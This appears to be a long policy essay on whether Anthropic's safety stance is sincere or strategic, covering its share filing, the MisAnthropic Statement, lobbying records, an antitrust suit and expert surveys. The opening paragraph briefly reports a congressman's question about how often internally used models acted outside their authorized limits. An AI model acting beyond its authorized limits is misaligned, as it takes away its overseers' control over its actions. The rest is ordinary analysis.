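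His point about the length of Anthropic's safety reports also needs qualifying, because the company chooses what to include, even if few companies publish bad news about their own products. Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, complained in September that Anthropic's reply about several cybersecurity incidents was "insufficient". The company had not released the logs he wanted or addressed how often models used inside the company had acted outside their authorized limits. A company risks more by answering a critic's questions than by answering its own, so a full reply to Casar would have been better evidence of openness than long reports.

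### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the document an American company must submit before it first sells shares to the public. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors in it, so they have a strong reason to report their finances accurately and list every risk they can think of. Anthropic's risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

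Anthropic warned in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Accelerationists who think the company invents such fears to influence lawmakers have to explain why it would repeat them to potential investors. But the warning is only modest evidence of sincerity, because leaving it out after years of public speeches on the subject would have been legally risky.

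The passages on politics are more useful for judging costs. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company's lawyers evidently thought the hostility was real enough to matter to shareholders. Anthropic also named Amodei's reputation as a risk to the business, which suggests that his reputation is valuable to the company. Both disclosures fit the general pattern, in which the safety position brings losses and gains.

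Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company in its filing, playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The company told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but that the rest of Amodei's plan for a slower pace had to apply to the whole industry. Mowshowitz thought the core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and he noted Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

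The spending fits that description. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that most of that money went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. The filing also disclosed about $800 billion in contracts for future computing power, well above the $500 billion on Calvin's list. Mowshowitz put the company's money on hand at $131 billion, so it can pay for the contracts only by growing enormously or raising far more money.

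These contracts are also a costly signal, but of a different intention. A company that expected to slow down soon would be reluctant to promise six times its cash for hardware. Amodei is right that such deals are ordinary business and that most of the items predate his call for a slower pace. But the obligations remain, and they make any future slowdown more expensive for Anthropic.

Anthropic's governance could make later sacrifices easier. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, while an independent trust generally elects most of the board. Ordinary investors could not easily force the founders to put profit first or stop them from doing so, and the structure doesn't show which the founders will choose.

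### The acts that come closest to a test

The best argument that Anthropic is sincere is that it has repeatedly accepted losses it could have avoided, in matters as different as weapons, China and biology. Each loss has a possible selfish explanation, as Amodei acknowledged, but a skeptic needs a different one for each. One former critic, who blogs as awestover, later regretted being too hard on the company, partly because of its "expensive signalling", though the same post also credited Google DeepMind with it.

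The best case for seeing Anthropic's safety stance as positioning is that none of these losses threatened the business. Anthropic became one of the most valuable companies in the world while taking them, and its willingness to take them attracted recruits. When a promise might have required it to stop building stronger models, it dropped the promise. A company that treated safety as part of its brand would also accept losses every year to maintain that brand and refuse to let it interfere with the product.

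Either conscience or business interest could explain most of these acts. Strict biological filters prevent both deaths and lawsuits. Supporting SB 53 may make AI safer, and it also gives Anthropic influence over the rules. An observer who sees only the decision can't tell which motive was decisive, and the people who made the decision may not know either.

The refusal to give in to the Department of War comes closest to distinguishing the two, since the company knew the threat, could easily have avoided it and could not count on any reward. The ban on Chinese customers is next, followed by the gift of stock, which was enormous but has little to do with regulation. On the other side, the change to the RSP is the most informative item on Calvin's list.

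An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh one act from each list. Suppose a sincere company had a 60% chance of refusing the department and a strategic one had a 15% chance. The refusal would be four times as likely from a sincere company, so it would raise a reader's confidence that Anthropic is sincere from 50% to 80%. Then suppose a sincere company had a 50% chance of dropping the promise to stop and a strategic one had a 90% chance. Dropping the promise would be about 0.56 times as likely from a sincere company, so it would lower that confidence to 69%. Someone convinced by Alexander's argument would think a sincere company more likely to drop the promise, so their confidence would fall by less.

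Embedded evaluators may eventually provide better evidence, and they are closer to Spence's original example. An honest company that admits them gives up some secrecy and convenience, but a company with something to hide stands to lose much more. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. How much outsiders learn from this will depend on whether the evaluators are free to publish what they find.

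A pause would be a harder test of a company's sincerity. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) replied to Alexander with a limited version, in which one company stops its research on stronger models, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if no other company follows. This mostly avoids the usual objection that a company that stops alone gives up the race for good. The pause would hurt only the company that paused, so an insincere company would have little reason to try it. A sincere one might still decline if it thought that even a short pause would lose it a lead it could not regain.

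## The statement that both camps signed in November 2026

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, people from both camps signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short attack on the company. The share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). We can learn little about Anthropic from separate complaints by accelerationists and safety advocates, because each camp's complaint is what one would expect from its views. A complaint they share might point to a fault that both can see.

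The statement is three sentences and 69 words long. The signatories first write that Anthropic warns recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". Next they accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". In a short preamble, they say they singled out Anthropic, though its rivals are racing too, because it alone presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends.

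The signatories did not accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the danger, though fear-mongering was half of David Sacks's original charge. Nor did they call for a pause or any particular law. Doing either would probably have driven away one of the camps.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement. Its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said only that CAIS had "joined" a coalition. But Constantin (2026) named CAIS as the organizer in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, and six days later CAIS's own newsletter said it had led the effort. A safety group therefore probably had the most influence over the wording.

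### Who signed

The website named 92 people at its launch. The table sorts them by the job titles they gave.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | 2 | Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, and the programmer George Hotz |
| Open-source advocates | 4 | Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Joseph Jacks of OSS Capital |
| Leaders and staff of groups concerned with AI risk | about 20 | Nate Soares, Max Tegmark, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, and Maxime Fournes and Holly Elmore of PauseAI's global and American groups |
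| Academics outside those groups | about 43 | The psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the law professor Lawrence Lessig |
| Others | about 23 | Novelists, climate campaigners, technology executives and a former prime minister of Nepal |

The boundaries between these groups are rough. Several of the academics, such as Roman Yampolskiy, work on AI risk, and an open-source advocate doesn't necessarily want AI built as fast as possible. But on any reasonable count, safety advocates far outnumbered accelerationists. The people who had made the accusation of regulatory capture most forcefully, including Sacks, Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, were not among the 92 signatories. They may have disagreed with the text, not wanted to appear alongside the other signatories, or never been invited.

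Even on the safety side, some signatories had little in common. Émile Torres, a philosopher and journalist, campaigns against futurist philosophies that have influenced parts of the AI safety movement. About a dozen signatories were mathematicians or mathematical physicists, including three Fields medalists, and most of the group had no known position on AI regulation.

The number of signatories grew from about 430 by the evening of November 19 (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*) to at least 750 three days later (Alvy, 2026, *El manifiesto misantrópico*) and more than 1,000 by November 24. Alvy's count included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who was not on the list at launch. Anyone could sign by filling in a form and confirming an email address, so the total partly measures how widely news of the statement had spread.

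### What the charges mean to different signatories

Anyone can check most of the charge about racing. CAIS complained that Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage, and Anthropic's share filing contained both the warnings and the plan to use AI to build better AI. The signatories can agree that the warnings and the plan fit badly together and still disagree about which is wrong. Soares wants the company to change its conduct. Verdon leads a movement that wants AI built fast, so he can hardly object to the speed, but he might think the warnings are false or object to one company reaching self-improving AI first.

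The charge about branding also starts from a point Anthropic accepts. Dario Amodei has said that responsible practices attract recruits and customers to the company, so the only dispute is whether it deserves its reputation. Elmore argued in *Anthropic delenda est* that it does not. She accused Anthropic of "safety washing" for popularizing the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it, when nobody knows whether that is true.

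But critics disagree about whether Anthropic frightens the public too little or too much. Soares, in the post he published as So8res, complained that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to a researcher who had just resigned. The investor Gavin Baker had complained a month earlier, Kahn reported, that Amodei was adding to the public's hostility to AI, which had made it harder to build data centers. Baker was not one of the 92, but his complaint is the usual accelerationist one.

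The charge about weakened pledges comes closest to meaning the same thing to everyone. Nobody disputes that Anthropic weakened its policy in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The word "quietly" is more doubtful. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf of the institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". An announcement meant to reassure customers would not be quiet. Accelerationists also have no obvious reason to miss the pledge, though they can cite its loss as proof that Anthropic's promises are unreliable.

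The two camps agree least on what "self-serving regulation" means. Sacks meant rules too strict for Anthropic's rivals. CAIS meant nearly the opposite, accusing the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, also summarized the complaint as a retreat from promises about regulation. Open-source advocates have their own version. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) argued in July that Anthropic opposed banning open-weight models but wanted to ban everything that made them good.

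Verdon, Hotz and Wolf don't seem to have explained publicly which meaning each had in mind. Anthropic's record suggests how much the meanings differ.

| What Anthropic did | A safety advocate's likely objection | An accelerationist's or open-source advocate's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Asked California to remove most of SB 1047's enforcement before harm | It freed Anthropic from supervision | None, except that the bill should have been weaker still |
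| Endorsed SB 53 | The law required little that Anthropic was not already doing | The law costs more for rivals without safety protocols |
| Drafted a federal bill that would override state rules | It would cancel stricter laws | Little, since many of them want states to leave AI alone |
| Made policy requests affecting open models | Little, and some would want stricter limits | The requests would protect Anthropic from free competitors |

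The endorsement of SB 53 is the only one of these acts that both groups have a reason to call self-serving, and their reasons differ. The two complaints about SB 53 can both be true, and some signatories may have believed both. But a reader can't infer that from the phrase, because it also suits people who believe only one.

The verdict that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" depends on how safety is defined. Khlaaf, who was not on the launch list, thinks Anthropic has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from existing products, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have used Claude in fraud, in attempts to write malicious software and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal Mexican government data. Preventing all of these crimes would not by itself satisfy Elmore, who considers it evil for anyone to try to build superintelligence without a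 scientific consensus on safety and the public's consent. Every frontier developer fails that standard.

The signatories probably agree most on the last charge, about power. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, said that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything", but he thought they all saw a threat in any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Critics who did not sign at launch had expressed the same fear. Baker described Amodei's vision as "maximalist", with only Anthropic and the American government deciding who could use extremely powerful AI, and Sacks called it "hubristic".

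The two camps agree about the danger but not about the remedy. Someone who runs a company like Hugging Face, which distributes open models, would naturally want many people to have powerful AI so that no single company controls it. PauseAI wants nobody to build it yet. Each would see the other's remedy as dangerous, or at least as a way of giving power to someone else.

Hendrycks's phrase "convinces itself" implies that Anthropic's leaders believe what they tell others. On this account, their sincerity is part of the danger, because people who think they are saving the world may see few reasons to limit their own power. That is a serious accusation, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company's fears are a pretext. It also doesn't fit Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture, which requires intent.

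### Whether a joint text is better evidence than separate attacks

A joint statement has the advantage that every signer must accept its wording, whereas a critic writing alone can exaggerate as much as followers will tolerate. Verdon and Tegmark both had to be willing to defend the text. If they could have agreed only on accurate claims, their signatures would be good evidence that the claims were accurate.

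However, both camps can also sign a claim because it is vague. One test is whether signatories would withdraw if the charge were more specific. If CAIS had written that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, probably nobody would have withdrawn. If it had replaced "self-serving regulation" with "regulation too weak to restrain it", some accelerationists might have withdrawn, and "regulation that shuts out competitors" might have lost many safety advocates. The two camps therefore agree that Anthropic dropped its pledge, but they may mean different things by "self-serving regulation".

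The number of signatories is weaker evidence of wider agreement than it seems. To use invented figures, suppose CAIS asked 200 prominent accelerationists and open-source advocates to sign, and six agreed. Only 3% would have signed, so the statement would be a poor guide to what the others thought. If CAIS had asked only eight, six would be 75%. The website would look the same in both cases, because it has no place for people to record that they read the statement and disagreed.

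Most signatories also had no special knowledge of why Anthropic acts as it does. None of the 92 listed a present or past job there, and an academic honor such as a Fields Medal does not help anyone learn why a company asked for a particular clause. Lessig has written for years about money and political influence, and Hart's economics research deals with who controls companies, so their judgment on concentrated power deserves attention.

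The statement made few new facts public. A reader who already thinks less of Anthropic because it dropped the promise to pause has no reason to lower their opinion again because a thousand people mentioned the same change. But the signatures are new evidence that distrust of the company extends well beyond people with a fixed position on AI regulation. The simplest form of the baseline reading, that the two camps object to Anthropic only because it stands between them on a scale of strictness, does not explain why they agree that its power is dangerous.

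### Replies, objections and the people who did not sign

Anthropic had faced a similar accusation two months earlier, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said it was "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The reply and the statement can both be true, since the best safeguards in an industry may still be too weak. Coxon and the signatories were asking whether anyone should take such risks, not how Anthropic compared with its rivals.

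Anthropic also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which City AM described as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. By then the policy no longer included the promise to pause unilaterally. Someone who read only the company's defense might have thought the commitment was stronger than it was, which gives some support to the charge about branding.

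Amodei addressed the lobbying charge in a post on X in early December, although he was replying to one safety advocate. He admitted that the draft federal bill's preemption clause was too broad, which partly concedes CAIS's version of the charge. He did not concede any of the accelerationists' version, because they had not complained that Anthropic wanted to override too many state laws.

Scott Alexander's general defense of careful companies that try to stay ahead is also an answer to the charge about racing, since it allows a company to fear the technology and still try to build it first. The word "yet" in the statement implies that doing both needs an excuse. Geoffrey Irving, who replied to Alexander by proposing a limited pause, signed the statement, so at least one signatory knew the argument and rejected it. Whether that rejection was right depends on how much a lead would be worth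 and what a company would do with one, and the statement doesn't establish either.

The statement might also backfire by the safety advocates' own standards, because an investor or customer who abandoned Anthropic over it could turn to a company that takes fewer precautions. Before the statement appeared, Elmore had answered a similar question by writing that Anthropic does the same harm as every company trying to build superintelligence, and does further harm by making the attempt respectable. Her answer is persuasive only if that respectability does more damage than Anthropic's extra precautions prevent. She may be right, but the signatories did not estimate either effect.

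Hendrycks has claimed that some groups privately agreed with the statement but were afraid to sign it. Their fear would be understandable, because the share sale was about to make many Anthropic employees rich, and some safety advocates already worried that these employees' donations would come to dominate the field's funding and squeeze out people who oppose the company. If this worry kept groups from signing, more safety advocates agree with the statement than the list of signatories suggests, and their silence is a small example of the power the signatories were complaining about.

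But Hendrycks did not name the groups, and an organizer has a reason to say that support is wider than it looks. Other groups may not have signed because they thought the statement unfair, and they would have had little reason to tell him so. Grant records could eventually make his claim much easier to believe if they showed that groups with no hope of money from Anthropic or its employees signed far more often than similar groups that depended on it.

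## Other AI companies and opinion outside both camps

Both sides have also attacked OpenAI and Google, although those companies' lobbying has differed a great deal from Anthropic's. The attacks on Anthropic are therefore weaker evidence about the company than if it were the only target.

### What the other companies asked for

In 2023, critics accused OpenAI of regulatory capture both for seeking regulation and for trying to weaken it. In May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most powerful AI models. That October, LeCun accused him, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. OpenAI was also lobbying European officials to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the company argued that models such as GPT-4 should not face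 strict duties unless somebody adapted them for a specific use. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites an OpenAI white paper, which urged European regulators to read their rules narrowly, as an example of regulatory capture.

OpenAI's later record is just as mixed. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked for federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025, but in 2026 it joined Anthropic in endorsing Illinois' SB 315. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-founded the political committee Leading the Future with Andreessen Horowitz. It has raised more than $125 million and campaigns against mandatory testing before release, among other things. OpenAI's head of global affairs says the company does not directly fund such committees.

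Google has lobbied more consistently. It opposed SB 1047, and trade groups that represent it opposed SB 53 and SB 315. In Europe, Google DeepMind wanted regulators to target uses of AI rather than general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute advised both Google DeepMind and OpenAI to align their policy positions with what they say about safety, a milder version of the safety advocates' criticism.

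Meta has mostly faced only that charge. It sought exemptions for open models in Europe, lobbied against SB 1047 and opposed New York's RAISE Act through affiliated groups. It asked for few new rules that might have hurt competitors.

| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | SB 315, 2026 | Federal preemption, 2025 | Main charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed the moratorium | Protective rules and weak rules |
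| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position | Endorsed | Supported | Protective rules and weak rules |
| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed | Wanted federal leadership | Protective rules and weak rules |
| Meta | Opposed | No public position | Trade group opposed | Supported | Weak rules |

Three of the four companies drew both charges, and two of those three opposed bills that Anthropic supported, so criticism from both sides doesn't reliably identify a company with a middle position. Any company whose leaders warn of catastrophe while selling the technology may attract it, because the warnings offend accelerationists and the selling offends safety advocates. Meta's leaders have seldom given such warnings. Four companies are too few to establish this explanation, however. The comparison also can't show how often an insincere company attracts both kinds of critic, because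 the motives of OpenAI and Google are no better known than Anthropic's.

The differences in the companies' lobbying are more informative than the similar criticism they received. Anthropic was the only one of the four to endorse SB 53 and to oppose preemption in 2025. But most of the table comes from the institute's record, which is incomplete. It lists no position for Anthropic on the RAISE Act, although Jack Clark publicly criticized the bill, and it may have missed statements by the other companies too.

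Smaller companies lobby too. The institute quotes Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, as saying that large companies exaggerate existential risk to win rules that lock out smaller competitors. Yet in interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts independently cited Mistral as an example of improper influence. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the company and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from European requirements. Mensch may be right about his larger rivals, but his company also stood to gain if regulators believed him.

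### The lawsuit over slowing down

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for the companies' chatbots. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable.

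The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

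The subscribers draw on arguments from both camps. Their economic theory is accelerationist because they treat slower progress as a loss to consumers. But their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

The suit does not allege regulatory capture, which requires a government to act. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American courts make a similar distinction. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, competitors may generally lobby together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals. The doctrine comes partly from a case in which railroads had campaigned for laws against truckers. If the four companies persuaded Congress to impose the same slowdown, their subscribers would probably have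 no antitrust claim, but the accelerationists' claim of capture would be stronger.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and wrote in the essay that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Amodei's caution could reflect respect for the law, though an accelerationist might see the waiver as a favor to the largest companies.

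The suit accuses four companies of the same thing, so it offers little evidence of what sets Anthropic apart. Praising an essay is not the same as making a deal, so the subscribers still have to show that the companies committed themselves to something. Anthropic kept releasing stronger models after the essay appeared.

### Coming first with a C+

The Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, signed the MisAnthropic Statement, grades AI companies twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six categories. Seven outside experts then graded the categories they knew about, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each category, then averaged the six category grades.

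| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The experts graded against fixed standards instead of ranking the companies, so all nine could have earned an A or an F. Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six categories. Its worst grade was for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

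A company can be the best of its group and still fail to meet an adequate standard. A ferry with life jackets for 65% of its passengers may be the safest in a fleet where no other has enough for 60%. Someone who must cross today should take it, but an inspector who requires a life jacket for everyone should stop it from sailing. Similarly, a customer choosing between Claude and ChatGPT needs to know how the companies compare, while a legislator deciding whether the industry can be trusted without new laws needs to know how well each company meets the standard.

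The computer scientist Stuart Russell was one of the seven experts and later signed the statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The grades he gave are confidential, but he could have ranked Anthropic first and signed the statement without contradicting himself.

The ranking is more credible because some of the people who produced it had little reason to flatter Anthropic. Tegmark had attacked the company's requests on SB 1047. Another of the experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel wrote the list of complaints that Amodei answered in October.

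However, they shared the safety advocates' standards. Under the institute's guidance, a company can earn an A for information sharing only if, among other things, it advocates "for stronger safety and accountability standards" in public and to legislators. Anthropic's support for SB 53 therefore counts in its favor whether or not the law burdens its rivals more. An accelerationist who thinks such laws are the problem has no reason to accept the grade.

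The ratings also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute can't verify their claims and acknowledges having trouble telling a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. This helps Anthropic, whose best grade was for information sharing, but it doesn't explain its whole lead. Anthropic still leads OpenAI, by about 2.4 to 2.0, when that category is left out and the other letter grades are converted into points.

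Like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some of the four companies pointed to what competitors might do. Because companies with different leaders did much the same under the same pressure, Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is weaker evidence of something particular to its leaders. That doesn't make the change harmless. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement for it.

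The institute also found that leaders' statements about safety at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how the companies did business or lobbied. It did not include Anthropic in that criticism, but it had stopped collecting evidence four months before Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would have been an obvious test of whether Anthropic's lobbying matched its leaders' statements.

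### What policy experts worried about

Kevin Wei and his co-authors conducted 17 interviews about capture in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Interviewees saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most.

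| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, by shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for instance through research funding | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

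Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One thought AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not managed to commercialize their products, a reason that no longer holds. The other said regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, an argument that has since become stronger. Most of the 17 interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many disliked how much influence the industry had.

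A former congressional staffer described the advantage a law like SB 53 could give Anthropic, saying large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Wei and colleagues cited the Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of a company practice that experts feared would set the agenda for regulation. SB 53 came a year and a half later. The sequence fits the staffer's description, but it would also fit if Anthropic had found a sensible practice and legislators had copied it.

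Wei and colleagues interviewed a small, non-random sample. The numbers in the table show how many interviewees considered a channel important, not how much it changed any law. The list of channels may also have prompted interviewees to mention some they would not otherwise have thought of. The interviews took place before California's legislature voted on SB 1047, so the interviewees could not judge how AI companies would behave once serious bills were close to passing.

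*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and counted 249 examples of what the paper calls corporate capture. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. Because the articles came from coverage of only four events, the count can't show how common each tactic is overall.

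*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator, partly because of the danger of capture, yet describes the technology industry as "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. The opposite history would have better supported the paper's case against a regulator. Anthropic could be an exception, but accelerationists need evidence from its own conduct to show that.

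### Whether the companies invented the danger

The accusation of fear-mongering depends partly on whether people with nothing to gain share the same fears. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) called three cynical explanations for the companies' warnings "clearly false": that the warnings are meant to advertise how powerful the product is, to distract from present harms, or to make regulatory capture easier.

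He first pointed to opinion outside the companies. A 2024 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

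*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the median answer to a question about this danger was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. If more than half of the researchers in the newer survey answered 10% or higher, the median at least doubled. The two questions may have been worded differently, so the real increase could be smaller.

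Alexander claimed that independent experts are "just as concerned" as those at big companies. His figures do not compare the two groups, but they do show that the fear is common outside the industry, which is enough to answer the charge that companies made it up.

His second argument is about Amodei himself. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate about the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first campaigners on the subject. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he worried about an arms race in which companies neglected safety and hoped to make them cooperate. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO.

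This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the idea of a coordinated slowdown to protect Anthropic's lead, because he was promoting something like it four years before Anthropic existed. It is also better evidence of his sincerity than anything he has said since, because he had no AI company to protect at the time.

People who left the industry say much the same. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that AI developers' fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post. Coxon had worked at the company and had no wish to defend it, so his word on this deserves more weight than an admirer's.

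None of this shows that Anthropic asks for the right rules, since one company can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Amodei may have feared superintelligence since 2013 and still sincerely think that, of two ways to reduce the danger, the one that suits Anthropic is wiser. The survey can't detect this bias, because a researcher who expects a 10% chance of extinction might favor licensing, a ban, more research money or no new law at all.

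*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey, more directly about policy, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That result supports the general aim of Amodei's September essay but not Anthropic's draft bill, which set no limit on the pace of development.

Experts also share the accelerationists' fear of centralized power. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 dangers over three rounds in late 2025. They placed the centralization of power among the five likely to do the most severe harm within five years, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. They also gave it more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome even if governments and companies took practical precautions. An independent expert could therefore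 agree with Anthropic that AI is dangerous while sharing its critics' concern that the company could gain too much power.

### A critic who believes Amodei

Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing the manifestos of technology executives, thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. Karpf would not say the same of Altman or Musk. But he also thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic.

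His main complaint is that Amodei supports regulation only when it gives Anthropic an advantage, by requiring other companies to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. His complaint is almost exactly what the former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues two years earlier.

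Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is more specific. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks accept supervisors because the government makes them. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn, the good ones will eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's funders pay them as much as the staff earn, they will depend on the company's success. He expected something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

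How evaluators are paid is a real problem, and Anthropic had suggested a partial solution in its own framework in June, a common fund to pay them. Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. Amodei's proposals also may not all favor Anthropic, since he wanted to slow a race that Karpf himself thought Anthropic was winning.
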